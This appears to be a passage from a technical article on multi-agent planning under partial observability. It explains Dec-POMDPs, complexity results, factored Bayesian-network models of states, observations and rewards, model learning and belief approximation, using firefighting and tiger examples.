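# Factored State Representations in Multi-Agent Planning under Partial Observability

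## Planning with hidden state, by one controller or by several agents

Multi-agent planning under partial observability is the problem of deciding in advance how several decision-makers, called agents, should act over time when none of them can see the whole state, which is the situation at a given moment. Researchers in artificial intelligence and control theory use it to model robot teams, sensor networks that must save power, and routers that pass packets to their neighbours. A state usually has many parts. For a team that fights fires along a street, it comprises the fire level of every house, and each extra house multiplies the number of possible states. A factored representation describes the state through these parts, called state variables, and records which of them affect which. A planner can then use the fact that a fire at one end of the street has no immediate effect on the other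 end. How much this helps depends on the kind of planning problem, and the kinds differ mainly in who sees what.

### One decision-maker

The simplest model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step an agent sees the current state, chooses an action and earns a reward. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The number of steps is the horizon, $h$. A plan, or policy, for an MDP only has to assign an action to each state at each step.

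In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the state directly. After each action it receives an observation $o$, which may be noisy or may fit several states equally well. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) defines a POMDP by eight components: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $\Pr(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $R$, a set of observations, observation probabilities $\Pr(o\mid a,s')$, a horizon, and an initial state distribution $b^0$. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over the horizon.

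The latest observation is generally a poor guide to the state, so the agent has to draw on its history, the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Fortunately it can compress that history into a belief, a probability distribution over states. If the belief is $b$ and the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s')=\frac{\Pr(o\mid a,s')\,\sum_{s}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

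The sum is the probability of reaching a given state after the action. Multiplying by the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A standard test problem illustrates the update. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger equally likely to be behind either one and a treasure behind the other. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent hears one growl from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and after a second it rises to 0.97. Two growls from the left and one from the right give a belief of 0.85 in any order, so three different histories lead to the same belief.

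Merging those histories costs the agent nothing. The expected reward of an action is the average of $R(s,a)$ weighted by $b$. The probability of each possible next observation also follows from $b$, and the update turns $b$, $a$ and $o$ into the next belief without consulting anything earlier. Working backwards from the last step, the best achievable value $V^t$ from step $t$ onwards therefore depends on the belief alone:

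$$V^t(b)=\max_{a}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V^{t+1}(b')\Big]$$

Here $V$ is zero once the horizon has passed. The belief is a lossless summary in the sense that an agent that acts on it does as well as one that remembers everything. The equation also accounts for the value of information. Listening slightly reduces the immediate reward, but it is worthwhile when the sharper belief leads to choices that more than make up for the loss.

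### Three ways to add agents

Three models share the same setup for $n$ agents. At every step, each agent chooses an action, and the transitions and rewards depend on the joint action, which combines all $n$ choices. The environment then produces a joint observation with one component for each agent.

In a multi-agent POMDP (MPOMDP), the agents share all their observations immediately, with no reward penalty for communicating. They have the same joint history and can compute the same joint belief, so one controller can choose the joint action. An MPOMDP is therefore a POMDP with large sets of actions and observations, and an optimal policy is still one that maximizes expected total reward.

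A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) keeps the single team reward but gives each agent only its own component of the observation. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that the two models have the same usual list of components and differ only in the information on which the agents may act. Planning is still centralised. A planner with the full model computes a policy for each agent beforehand, and the agents then carry out their policies separately. They do not observe the rewards, since a reward could reveal something about the state that their observations do not. Any message between agents must be modelled as an ordinary action and observation.

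The planner looks for a joint policy, one policy per agent, with the highest expected team reward. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves that with a finite horizon at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic, so the planner can ignore randomised ones. It also shows that the value of the corresponding MPOMDP is an upper bound on what the team can achieve when each agent acts only on its own observations.

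In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), agents still have private observations, but each has its own reward function. A joint policy that is better for one agent may be worse for another, so in general no joint policy is optimal for all of them. Analysts look for a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others', meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A finite game always has an equilibrium if the agents may randomise, but it can have several, and the model does not specify which one to choose.

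A team's optimum is always an equilibrium, but not every equilibrium is optimal. Suppose two firefighters can save either a large house or a small one, but only by working together. If both plan to go to the small house, neither gains by switching alone, yet the team would do better if both switched. Methods that improve one agent's policy at a time can get stuck in such an equilibrium.

### Why separated agents cannot use the joint belief

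An agent would need the joint action and joint observation to update the joint belief, but during execution it has only its own action and observation. A two-agent version of the tiger problem shows how much the team can lose as a result. The team loses 2 points if both agents listen. It gains 20 if they open the treasure door together, loses 50 if they open the tiger's door together, and loses 100 if they open different doors. If one agent listens while the other opens a door, the team gains 9 if it is the treasure door and loses 101 if it is the tiger's.

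If the agents play two steps and share their observations, both listen in the first step. With probability 0.745 they hear the tiger on the same side, their joint belief that it is there rises to 0.97, and they open the other door together. Otherwise they hear it on different sides, the belief returns to 0.5, and they listen again. The expected total reward is about 10.8.

If the doors, sensors and rewards stay the same but the agents cannot share what they hear, an agent that has heard a growl from the left cannot tell whether the joint belief would be 0.97 or 0.5. If each agent acts on what it heard, they open different doors about a quarter of the time, and the second step alone has an expected value of about −12. The best joint policy is to listen twice and never open a door, for a total of −4.

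Each agent could instead keep a private belief over states, given assumptions about the others' policies, but this belief is not enough to choose an action. The agent must also predict what the others will do, which depends on what they have observed and on their policies. Planners do use richer beliefs, such as a distribution over states and the other agents' future policies. Oliehoek and Amato explain that such beliefs help with what-if reasoning during planning, when the planner can assume policies for the others. They do not give a separated agent a ready-made substitute for the joint belief, because the planner has yet to find those policies.

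If the planner holds the other agents' policies fixed, the remaining agent's problem becomes a POMDP again. Its hidden state consists of the original state and the other agents' observation histories. The remaining agent then has a well-defined best response, but the state space grows quickly with time.

In general, each agent's policy in a Dec-POMDP must map its private history of actions and observations to actions. If the policy is deterministic, the observations suffice, because an agent that knows its own policy can reconstruct its past actions from them. Planners can sometimes merge histories without loss, but no known summary can replace an agent's private history in general, as the belief state does for a single agent in a POMDP.

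### Counting the policies

*Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2008) describes a firefighting problem with three agents and four houses in a row. At each step, every agent chooses between two neighbouring houses, then observes either flames or no flames. An agent has only an empty history at the first step, but by the fourth it has received three observations and could have any of $2^3=8$ observation histories. A decision rule for that step assigns one of the two actions to each history, so each agent has $2^8=256$ possible rules.

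| Step | Histories per agent | Decision rules per agent | Joint rules for three agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 8 | 256 | 16,777,216 |
| 5 | 16 | 65,536 | about 280 trillion |

If every agent has $|A_i|$ actions and $|O_i|$ observations, the number of joint rules for the last step is $|A_i|^{\,n|O_i|^{h-1}}$. The horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent, so the growth is doubly exponential. A complete policy also includes the rules for the earlier steps, and the number of complete joint policies is

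$$|A_i|^{\,n(|O_i|^{h}-1)/(|O_i|-1)}$$

For the three firefighters over four steps, this comes to $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion. The number grows very quickly as the set of observations gets larger. For a benchmark in which two robots push boxes, with four actions and five observations each, Oliehoek and Amato give about 17 million joint policies for two steps and about $7\times10^{187}$ for four.

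A central controller that sees every agent's observations has an easier task than separated agents, even though it must handle more histories. At the fourth step, the three firefighters have $8^3=512$ joint histories. If that is the last step, the controller can treat each joint history separately and compare eight joint actions, which makes 4,096 comparisons in all. Separated agents cannot split the problem this way. Each firefighter must take the same action after a given history, whichever of the 64 possible combinations of histories the other two have, so the agents' choices depend on one another.

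### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Algorithms can avoid listing every policy, but there is a limit to how much computation they can save. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states.

NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine could settle in exponential time if it could correctly guess a solution and only had to check it. For a Dec-POMDP, the question is whether some joint policy has at least a given value. The machine guesses the policy, which may take exponential time just to write down, and then computes its value. A problem is complete for NEXP if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently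 into it, so nothing in NEXP is harder. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no such algorithm solves all Dec-POMDPs. If NEXP is also larger than deterministic exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases need more than exponential time. By contrast, finite-horizon MDPs are solvable in polynomial time, and finite-horizon POMDPs are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

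The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can cover a large square board so that all neighbours match. In the planning problem, two board positions are chosen at random, and each agent sees one of them and must name a tile for it. The team avoids a penalty only if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling. Since neither agent knows the other's position, their policies must together encode a tiling of the whole board, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the puzzle. A controller that saw both positions would only need to name two tiles that fit each other.

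Bernstein and colleagues proved the same hardness for problems in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state. Dividing the observations among the agents is therefore enough to make planning this hard.

Accepting a slightly worse plan does not reduce the worst-case complexity either. Oliehoek and Amato cite Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein's *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) for the result that finding a joint policy whose value is within a fixed error of the optimum is also NEXP-complete. With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Allen and Zilberstein's *Complexity of Decentralized Control* cites a proof that games between competing teams have higher complexity than the cooperative case.

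All these results concern the hardest problems in a class. They do not rule out methods that do well on problems with exploitable structure, and some restricted classes are provably easier.

### Where the growth comes from

The computation needed for planning depends on the numbers of states, joint actions, joint observations, and histories. The number of states is exponential in the number of state variables. Four houses with three fire levels each have $3^4=81$ states, and eleven such houses have 177,147. The numbers of joint actions and joint observations are each exponential in the number of agents. If each firefighter has two actions and two observations, three firefighters have eight joint actions and eight joint observations, and ten firefighters have 1,024 of each. The number of histories grows with the number of time steps, even when there are few states. The two-agent tiger problem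 has only two states but about $10^{60}$ joint policies for six steps.

An MPOMDP has only the first three kinds of growth, because its joint belief summarizes the histories. A Dec-POMDP has all four. A compact description of the fire levels can make the model much smaller, but each firefighter still has eight histories at the fourth step. A planner for separated agents therefore also needs structure that limits how their choices depend on one another.

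## Factored models of states, observations and rewards

A factored model replaces the large tables of a flat model with a small table for each part of the system. The three firefighters and their row of four houses are a good example because what happens to a house depends only on that house, its neighbours and the agents who go there. The paper by Oliehoek and colleagues on locality of interaction gives the problem the following rules.

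Each house has a fire level of 0 (no fire), 1 or 2. Agent 1 can go to house 1 or 2, agent 2 to house 2 or 3, and agent 3 to house 3 or 4. Once the agents have chosen, the levels change at random:

- Two agents at the same house put its fire out completely.
- One agent alone lowers the level by one point, with certainty if no neighbouring house is burning and with probability 0.6 otherwise.
- A burning house without an agent gets one point worse with probability 0.8 if a neighbour is burning, and with probability 0.4 if not.
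- A house without a fire or an agent catches fire with probability 0.8 if a neighbour is burning, and otherwise stays safe.

Each agent then observes the house it went to and sees flames with probability 0.2 if the fire level is 0, 0.5 if it is 1 and 0.8 if it is 2, so a single observation is only weak evidence of the fire level. The team's reward for the step is minus the sum of the new fire levels. At the start, all three levels are equally likely at every house.

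### One small table per house

The state here consists of four variables, the fire levels $x_1$ to $x_4$. A factored Dec-POMDP uses a two-stage dynamic Bayesian network to describe how such variables change. This is a directed graph with one column of nodes for the current state variables and the agents' actions, and a second column for the state variables one step later. An arrow from one node to another means that the first, called a parent, directly affects the second. Each node in the second column has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. The same graph and tables apply at every step.

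House 1 has three parents: its own level, the level of house 2 and the action of agent 1. House 2 has five, namely the levels of houses 1, 2 and 3 and the actions of agents 1 and 2. To find the probability of a complete transition, a planner takes one entry from each table and multiplies them:

$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_{k}\Pr\big(x_k'\mid \mathrm{pa}(x_k')\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(x_k')$ stands for the values of the parents of $x_k'$. Suppose the fire levels are 1, 2, 0 and 1, and the agents go to houses 1, 2 and 4. Houses 1 and 2 each have one agent and a burning neighbour, so each one's fire level drops by one with probability 0.6. House 3 has no agent and lies between two burning houses, so it catches fire with probability 0.8. House 4's only neighbour is not burning, so the agent there puts the fire out with probability 1. The probability that the levels become 0, 1, 1 and 0 is therefore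 $0.6\times0.6\times0.8\times1=0.288$.

The multiplication is valid because of conditional independence. Two variables $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, once $Z$ is known, learning $Y$ does not change the probabilities of $X$, that is, $\Pr(x\mid y,z)=\Pr(x\mid z)$. The missing arrows in the graph represent such assumptions. Given its three parents, the new level of house 1 is independent of the old levels of houses 3 and 4 and of what agents 2 and 3 do. Given the whole current state and the joint action, the four new levels are also independent of one another.

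A flat transition table has an entry for each combination of state, joint action and next state, or $81\times8\times81=52{,}488$ entries. In the factored model, house 1 has $3\times3\times2=18$ combinations of parent values and three possible new levels, which makes 54 entries. House 2 has $27\times4=108$ combinations and 324 entries. Houses 3 and 4 mirror houses 2 and 1, so the total is 756. Adding one house and one agent to the street multiplies the size of the flat table by 18 but adds only 324 entries to the factored model.

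| Table entries | Flat, 3 agents | Factored, 3 agents | Flat, 10 agents | Factored, 10 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transitions | 52,488 | 756 | about $3.2\times10^{13}$ | 3,024 |
| Observations | 5,184 | 108 | about $1.9\times10^{11}$ | 360 |
| Rewards | 648 | 252 | about $1.8\times10^{8}$ | 1,008 |

If there are $m$ two-valued state variables and none has more than $k$ parents among them, the tables for one action need at most $m2^k$ rows, compared with $2^{2m}$ entries in a flat table. The saving can be larger when the variables hardly interact. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999, online 2011) describe an office robot with six state variables and 400 states. For one simple way of moving around, 66 numbers replace a matrix of 160,000 entries. They call the example extreme because its variables evolve separately.

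### Observations and rewards

The observations in the table above factor in the same way. Agent $i$'s observation depends on where it went and on the new levels of the two houses it could have gone to, so its table has $2\times3\times3=18$ rows of two entries. The flat table has an entry for each combination of joint action, next state and joint observation. The product of the agents' tables is exact here because the sensors' errors are independent given the fire levels. If smoke could block all the cameras at once, the model would need a smoke variable with an arrow to every observation.

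Rewards combine by addition. The reward function is additive if it is a sum of local terms,

$$R(s,a)=\sum_e R_e(x_e,a_e),$$

where $x_e$ and $a_e$ are the few state variables and actions in the scope of term $e$. In the firefighting problem there is one term per house. The rules define it through the new fire level, but a planner can average over that level to get a function of the current state and actions. If house 1 is at level 1, house 2 is burning and agent 1 goes elsewhere, the expected reward from house 1 is $-(0.8\times2+0.2\times1)=-1.8$. The scope of this term is $x_1$, $x_2$ and agent 1. The local terms do not belong to particular agents: all three firefighters still work for the total.

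Some rewards cannot be decomposed this way. For example, a bonus for having every fire out at once needs a single term whose scope covers the whole street.

### Effects that come together

When an action has linked effects, the new variables are no longer independent given the old state. When the office robot leaves the hallway with coffee and mail, it spills the coffee with probability 0.3, and if it does, it also loses the mail with probability 0.5. It never loses the mail alone. The chance of losing both is 0.15, but multiplying the separate chances would give only $0.3\times0.15=0.045$.

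The modeller can correct this by adding an arrow inside the second column, from the new coffee variable to the new mail variable. The product formula still holds, with some parents now in $s'$, as long as the arrows form no cycle. Oliehoek and colleagues point out in their paper on influence that such arrows make a model more expressive. In their example, robots search a house for a lost object. An arrow from a robot's new location to the new value of "found" lets the robot detect the object on arrival. Without that arrow, detection has to depend on the robot's previous location, and the reward comes a step late.

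Arrows between variables in the same step can eliminate the saving in table size. If each variable depends on all the old ones and on all the new ones before it, the tables together become as large as the flat table. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe two ways to avoid these arrows. One is to merge the linked variables into a compound variable with a value for every combination. For example, two house variables with three levels each would become one variable with nine values. The other is to add a variable for the event that causes the effects. In the robot example, this variable has three values, for the robot losing nothing, only the coffee, or both.

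### Independence that holds only in some contexts

A conditional probability table can be longer than necessary. If agents 1 and 2 both go to house 2, its fire goes out whatever the three fire levels were, yet 27 of the table's 108 rows cover this case. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues formally defined such regularities in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1996, online 2013). $X$ and $Y$ are independent in the context $c$, a particular assignment of values to other variables, if $\Pr(x\mid y,c)=\Pr(x\mid c)$. The graph still needs the arrow from $Y$ to $X$ because $X$ depends on $Y$ in other contexts.

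A decision tree can record this. Each branching point tests one parent, and each leaf holds a probability distribution. The case where nobody goes to house 2 accounts for another 27 rows. For this case, the tree can first test house 2's own level. At level 2 the fire cannot get worse, so one leaf is enough. For each of levels 0 and 1, the tree tests whether house 1 is burning and, if it is not, whether house 3 is. The tree therefore needs seven leaves instead of 27 rows.

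The tree still stores some distributions twice, since a fire at house 1 and a fire at house 3 have the same effect. A decision graph lets several branches lead to one shared leaf, so five leaves are enough. An algebraic decision diagram is a decision graph that tests the variables in a fixed order, holds numbers at its leaves and stores identical parts once. The variables are usually binary, so representing a fire level would take two variables. Planners can add and multiply these diagrams without expanding them into tables.

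Trees also give a quick check of relevance. Boutilier and colleagues prove that a parent is irrelevant in a context if it appears on no branch that fits the context. If house 1 is burning, for example, no remaining branch tests house 3. The check can miss irrelevant parents. The level of house 1 makes no difference when house 3 is burning, but the tree tests house 1 first, so house 1 still appears on the branches that fit. The order of the tests also affects the tree's size, and in the worst case even the best tree is exponentially larger than a description that can combine conditions freely.

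For teams, the most useful contexts are often actions. If a firefighter could drive to any house, its action would be a parent of every house's fire level, and every table would grow. A tree for one house's fire level could first test whether the agent is at that house, then treat all other destinations alike.

### The senses of "factored"

Writers on planning apply the word "factored" to six different things. Three describe the problem: a state made of variables with local transition tables, observations with local tables, and a reward that is a sum of local terms. The other three arise in solving it. A belief is factored if it is a product of distributions over single variables or small groups. A value function is factored if it is a sum of functions with small scopes. A policy is factored if each action depends on only a few variables. None of these last three properties follows from the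 first three, and the street of houses is a counterexample for each.

The fire levels are independent at the start, so the initial belief is a product of one distribution per house. After one step, the belief generally no longer factors this way. Houses 1 and 3 are both next to house 2, so if nobody knows whether house 2 was burning, a new fire at house 1 makes a new fire at house 3 more likely. The new levels are independent given the old state, but they become dependent in the belief because it averages over the possible old states.

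The scopes of the value function's terms grow as the planner works backwards from the last step. At the last step, the term for house 1 involves two fire levels and one agent. One step earlier, it also involves house 3 and agent 2, because these affect house 2, which affects house 1.

If a controller sees all the fire levels, its best policy may choose one agent's action based on the entire street. Whether it should send agent 2 to house 2 depends on whether agent 1 is needed at house 1, and whether it can spare agent 2 from house 3 depends on agent 3 and house 4. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent's action depends instead on its private history, and compact tables do not shorten that history.

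Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) showed that a cleverer representation cannot compress every optimal solution, even for a single agent that sees the full state. They construct a family of factored MDPs with linear rewards whose optimal policies and value functions have no succinct form in any standard parametric representation. The result also holds for policies that are only roughly optimal.

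Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar separation for logical circuits of constant depth. In a broad class of MDPs, such circuits need only polynomial size to represent the transitions and rewards, but exponential size to represent the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards.

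### An exact description can still be hard to solve

A factored model is exact if its independence assumptions are true. Multiplying the local tables reproduces every entry of the flat table, and adding the local rewards reproduces the flat reward. Every joint policy therefore has the same value in both models, and the same joint policies are optimal. Any loss of value comes from false assumptions or from later approximations in the planner.

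The short description does not make the worst cases easy, however. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (2000), in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, note that when an MDP's states are listed one by one, linear programming finds an optimal infinite-horizon policy in time polynomial in the number of states. Each extra house triples the number of states while the factored description grows steadily, so the same algorithm can take time exponential in the length of the description. For fully observed problems in compact form, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is complete for deterministic exponential time, and some problems in that class provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the question is PSPACE-complete.

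In an earlier report, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (1997), the same four authors classified many combinations of representation and policy type. They found the exact complexity class in almost all cases, ranging from problems that parallel computers solve efficiently to exponential space. Liberatore (2004) notes that their compact models are circuits, while other researchers use decision trees, two-stage networks or decision diagrams.

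Decentralised planning is no easier in factored form in the worst case. Any flat Dec-POMDP is a factored one with a single state variable, so the NEXP-hardness that Bernstein and colleagues proved for two agents carries over. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks note that compact representations by themselves "offer no guarantee that the problem can be *solved* effectively". Factoring helps only if a problem has few dependencies and an algorithm can exploit this throughout the calculation.

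### When the independence is only approximately true

Suppose that houses 1 and 4 are at level 1, with no agents and no burning neighbours. Under the rules, each gets worse with probability 0.4. Now suppose that wind, which the model leaves out, always fans both fires or neither, so both houses get worse with probability 0.4 and neither does with probability 0.6. Multiplying the two local tables gives 0.16 and 0.36 for these outcomes, even though each table is accurate. The remaining 0.48 goes to outcomes where only one house gets worse, which never happen.

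Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give a bound that separates this kind of error from mistakes in the local tables. They measure error by total variation distance $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the next state after a given state and joint action, $P_i$ its marginal for component $i$, and $\hat P=\prod_i\hat P_i$ the factored model. Then

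$$D(P,\hat P)\;\le\; D\Big(P,\prod_i P_i\Big)+\sum_i D(P_i,\hat P_i).$$

The first term is the correlation that a product cannot represent, and it equals 0.48 for the two windblown fires. The second is the sum of the errors in the local tables. More data can shrink the local errors, but the correlation term remains until the modeller adds an arrow or a variable such as the wind. Shmueli and Shperberg state the bound for a learned simulator whose components are the agents' internal states, but it holds for products of distributions in general, so it also applies to houses.

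They also bound the effect on long-run cost when a fixed policy runs in the real system and in the model. If the average transition error is at most $\epsilon_P$, the error in the predicted cost per step is at most $\epsilon_c$, and costs vary within a range of $c_{\max}$, then over $h$ steps with discount factor $\gamma$ the two expected total costs differ by at most

$$\epsilon_c\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t+c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}t\,\gamma^t.$$

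Without discounting, the second sum is $h(h-1)/2$, so the effect of transition errors can grow with the square of the horizon. The same reasoning works for rewards. If the bound holds for both the model's best policy and the true optimal policy, the value of the model's best policy is below the optimum by at most twice the bound.

The bound is often far too loose. With the settings Shmueli and Shperberg used, 14 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, any transition error above 0.16 makes it larger than the greatest possible difference. They could not estimate the errors well enough to get a useful figure, and they call the bound uninformative on their tasks. When they measured the difference directly, the simulator underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third on a StarCraft battle and on a simulated running robot.

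Their analysis also gives an exact formula for the difference, which helps explain why the bound can be so loose. A transition error matters only through its effect on future reward, and errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, ignoring the wind doesn't change the expected reward of the next step, because the expected fire levels have the same sum whether or not the fires are correlated. The harm comes later, when the team may face two large fires at once, or fails to realise that flames at house 1 are evidence about house 4.

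### Learning the tables from data

If the probabilities are unknown, a learner must estimate them, and smaller tables need less data. With ten firefighters, the flat transition table has about 181 million rows, and each observed step provides an example for one of them. The factored model has 1,008 rows, and each step provides an example for eleven of them, one per house.

In a POMDP the learner does not see the states, so it cannot simply count transitions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) treats the unknown model as part of the hidden state. The learner keeps a belief over the current state, the graph and a set of counts for each row of each table. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about probabilities. If the counts for two outcomes are 2 and 8, the estimated probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.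 *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2008, online 2012) had already used the same approach to learn both graphs and tables for fully observed problems.

Katt and colleagues approximate the belief with a collection of samples, each containing a state, a graph and counts. Ordinary updates reweight and copy the samples but never change their graphs, so over time most samples can end up with the same graph, which may be wrong. To prevent this, the method occasionally creates new samples by repeatedly drawing a plausible sequence of past states given a model, then a new graph and counts given those states. The learner chooses actions by simulating possible futures from the samples.

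One test added seven irrelevant binary variables to a single-agent tiger problem, which raised the number of states from 2 to 256. The learner did not know how accurate listening was or which variables affected it. A learner with flat tables had not improved after 400 episodes. A factored learner that never created new samples got worse on average, because in some runs it settled on a graph with no arrow from the tiger's location to the sound. It then opened doors at random, for an expected return of −45. The full method, which does create new samples, avoided this. In a navigation task, it learned the model in fewer than 200 episodes, while the flat learner had not done so after 500.

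Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, aim for a guarantee instead of a best estimate. They assume the learner sees the state and knows the graph. From the data they compute a confidence interval for each probability in the local tables, and look for the policy with the best value under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. With a chosen confidence, 99.99% in their experiments, the policy does at least this well in the real system. All the intervals must hold at once, so small tables also help because they need fewer intervals, and each interval can then have a less strict confidence level.

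The worst case is harder to compute for a factored model because the set of products of allowed local distributions is generally not convex. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the worst case lies at a combination of corner points of the local sets, but there can be exponentially many corners. They therefore enclose the set of products in a slightly larger set that linear programming can handle. In all seven of their main test problems, the result matched the exact answer to the reported precision. On an aircraft collision problem, the calculation took 44 seconds instead of 42 minutes. In a learning experiment on the same problem, 60,000 simulated runs gave as good a guarantee as a million runs with flat tables.

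Both methods plan for one decision-maker. They could serve a team that shares all its observations, or a designer who learns the tables in advance and then plans for separated agents. Schnitzer and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the graph being correct. If the wind links two fires and the graph omits that link, the true model can lie outside the set that the intervals define, however much data the learner collects.

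## Beliefs over many state variables

In a POMDP or an MPOMDP, the controller's belief becomes very large when there are many state variables. For a street of eleven houses, it consists of 177,147 probabilities, even if the factored model's tables are small. Eleven short distributions would be enough if the houses were independent, but they rarely remain independent after the first few steps.

### How independent variables become dependent

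Suppose two houses each burn with probability 1/2, independently, and an observation then shows that at least one is burning. This rules out the state with no fire, and the other three states now have probability 1/3 each, so both houses burn with probability 1/3. The marginal probability of fire, meaning the probability for one house alone, is 2/3. A controller that stores only the marginals and multiplies them gets 4/9 for both houses burning, and still gives probability 1/9 to the state with no fire.

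Suppose also that sending an extra crew reduces the reward by 0.4 but adds 1 if both houses are burning. The true expected gain is 1/3 − 0.4, about −0.07, so the crew should stay where it is. With the product of the marginals, the gain appears to be 4/9 − 0.4, about +0.04, so the controller sends the crew. Losing the correlation also makes later inferences wrong. If an observation shows that house 1 is safe, house 2 must be burning, but the product still gives that a probability of only 2/3.

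Transitions also create dependence, as when two houses can both catch fire from the one between them. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) describe a network with few arrows whose variables all start independent. By the third time step no independence is left, and if the controller also receives observations, this takes only two steps. They conclude that a belief soon becomes fully correlated unless the process consists of completely separate parts.

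### Exact planning with merged states

Exact planners can avoid some of this growth by compressing the value function instead of the belief. Take a plan that specifies an action after every possible sequence of observations, and let $\alpha(s)$ be its expected total reward from state $s$. Its value at belief $b$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by $b$. With a finite horizon there are finitely many such plans, so the optimal value is

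$$V(b)=\max_{\alpha}\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s).$$

Dynamic programming builds longer plans from shorter ones by choosing a first action and an existing plan to follow after each possible observation. It keeps only the plans that are best for at least one belief. Checking a plan involves solving a linear program with one variable per state. For three firefighters who share their observations, there are eight joint actions for the last step and $8\times8^8$, or about 134 million, two-step plans before any are discarded.

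*Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* (Boutilier and Poole, 1996) proposed storing each $\alpha$ as a decision tree. States that reach the same leaf have the same value under the plan, so the plan's expected value depends only on their total probability.

In one example, a robot fetches coffee. The state has five yes-or-no variables: whether the user wants coffee, whether the user has coffee, whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, and whether the robot is wet. That makes 32 states, but the reward depends on only three of the variables, and the tree representing the reward has six leaves. To evaluate a trip to the coffee shop, the algorithm replaces each variable in the tree with the variables from the previous step that affect it. Rain and the umbrella determine whether the robot comes back wet, so they enter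 the tree, which grows to 12 leaves. Asking whether the user wants coffee changes none of the variables, so the tree for that action still has six leaves.

Boutilier and Poole gave no measurements, and they warned that the trees tend to get finer as the horizon grows. In the worst case, a tree has as many leaves as there are states, and the work of building it is wasted. They also suggested approximating the trees by cutting branches that make little difference. In the 12-leaf tree, for example, ignoring the umbrella changes no value by more than 0.5.

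Hansen and Feng (2000) produced the first working implementation in *Dynamic Programming for POMDPs using a Factored State Representation*, using decision diagrams instead of trees. Before discarding plans, their program groups states that have equal values under every plan in the current set, so the linear programs need only one variable per group. The results are identical to those of the flat algorithm. The table gives the time for one round of dynamic programming.

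| Problem | States | Average number of groups | Flat, seconds | Factored, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Artificial problem with no merging | 64 | 64.0 | 8,181.9 | 8,653.2 |
| Robot that inspects and paints parts | 64 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Artificial problem with much merging | 1,024 | 34.6 | 12,546.1 | 959.7 |
| Artificial problem with even more merging | 1,024 | 8.9 | 782.0 | 27.0 |

The largest speedup is a factor of 29, on a problem that Hansen and Feng describe as close to the best case for its size. Where no states merge, the factored version is 6% slower. It takes about seven times as long to calculate new plan values there, but this hardly affects the total time because most of it goes into discarding plans.

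Merging means each plan takes less memory to store and less time to compare, but it does not reduce the number of plans, which is often the greater obstacle in a POMDP. It also does not make use of additive rewards. If four houses are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, the 16 possible patterns of burning houses all have different totals, so no two states can be merged, even though the reward is a sum of four simple terms.

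### Dropping correlations after each step

The controller still needs a belief to choose a plan, even if the value function is compact. Boyen and Koller approximate this belief. The designer divides the variables into clusters, and the controller stores one distribution per cluster. At each step, the controller multiplies these distributions, applies the transition and observation tables exactly, and computes the new distribution of each cluster. It keeps only these new distributions, which discards the correlations between clusters. Standard algorithms for Bayesian networks can perform this update without listing every state if the network is sparse enough.

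To measure the error, Boyen and Koller use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of an approximate belief $\hat b$ from the true belief $b$:

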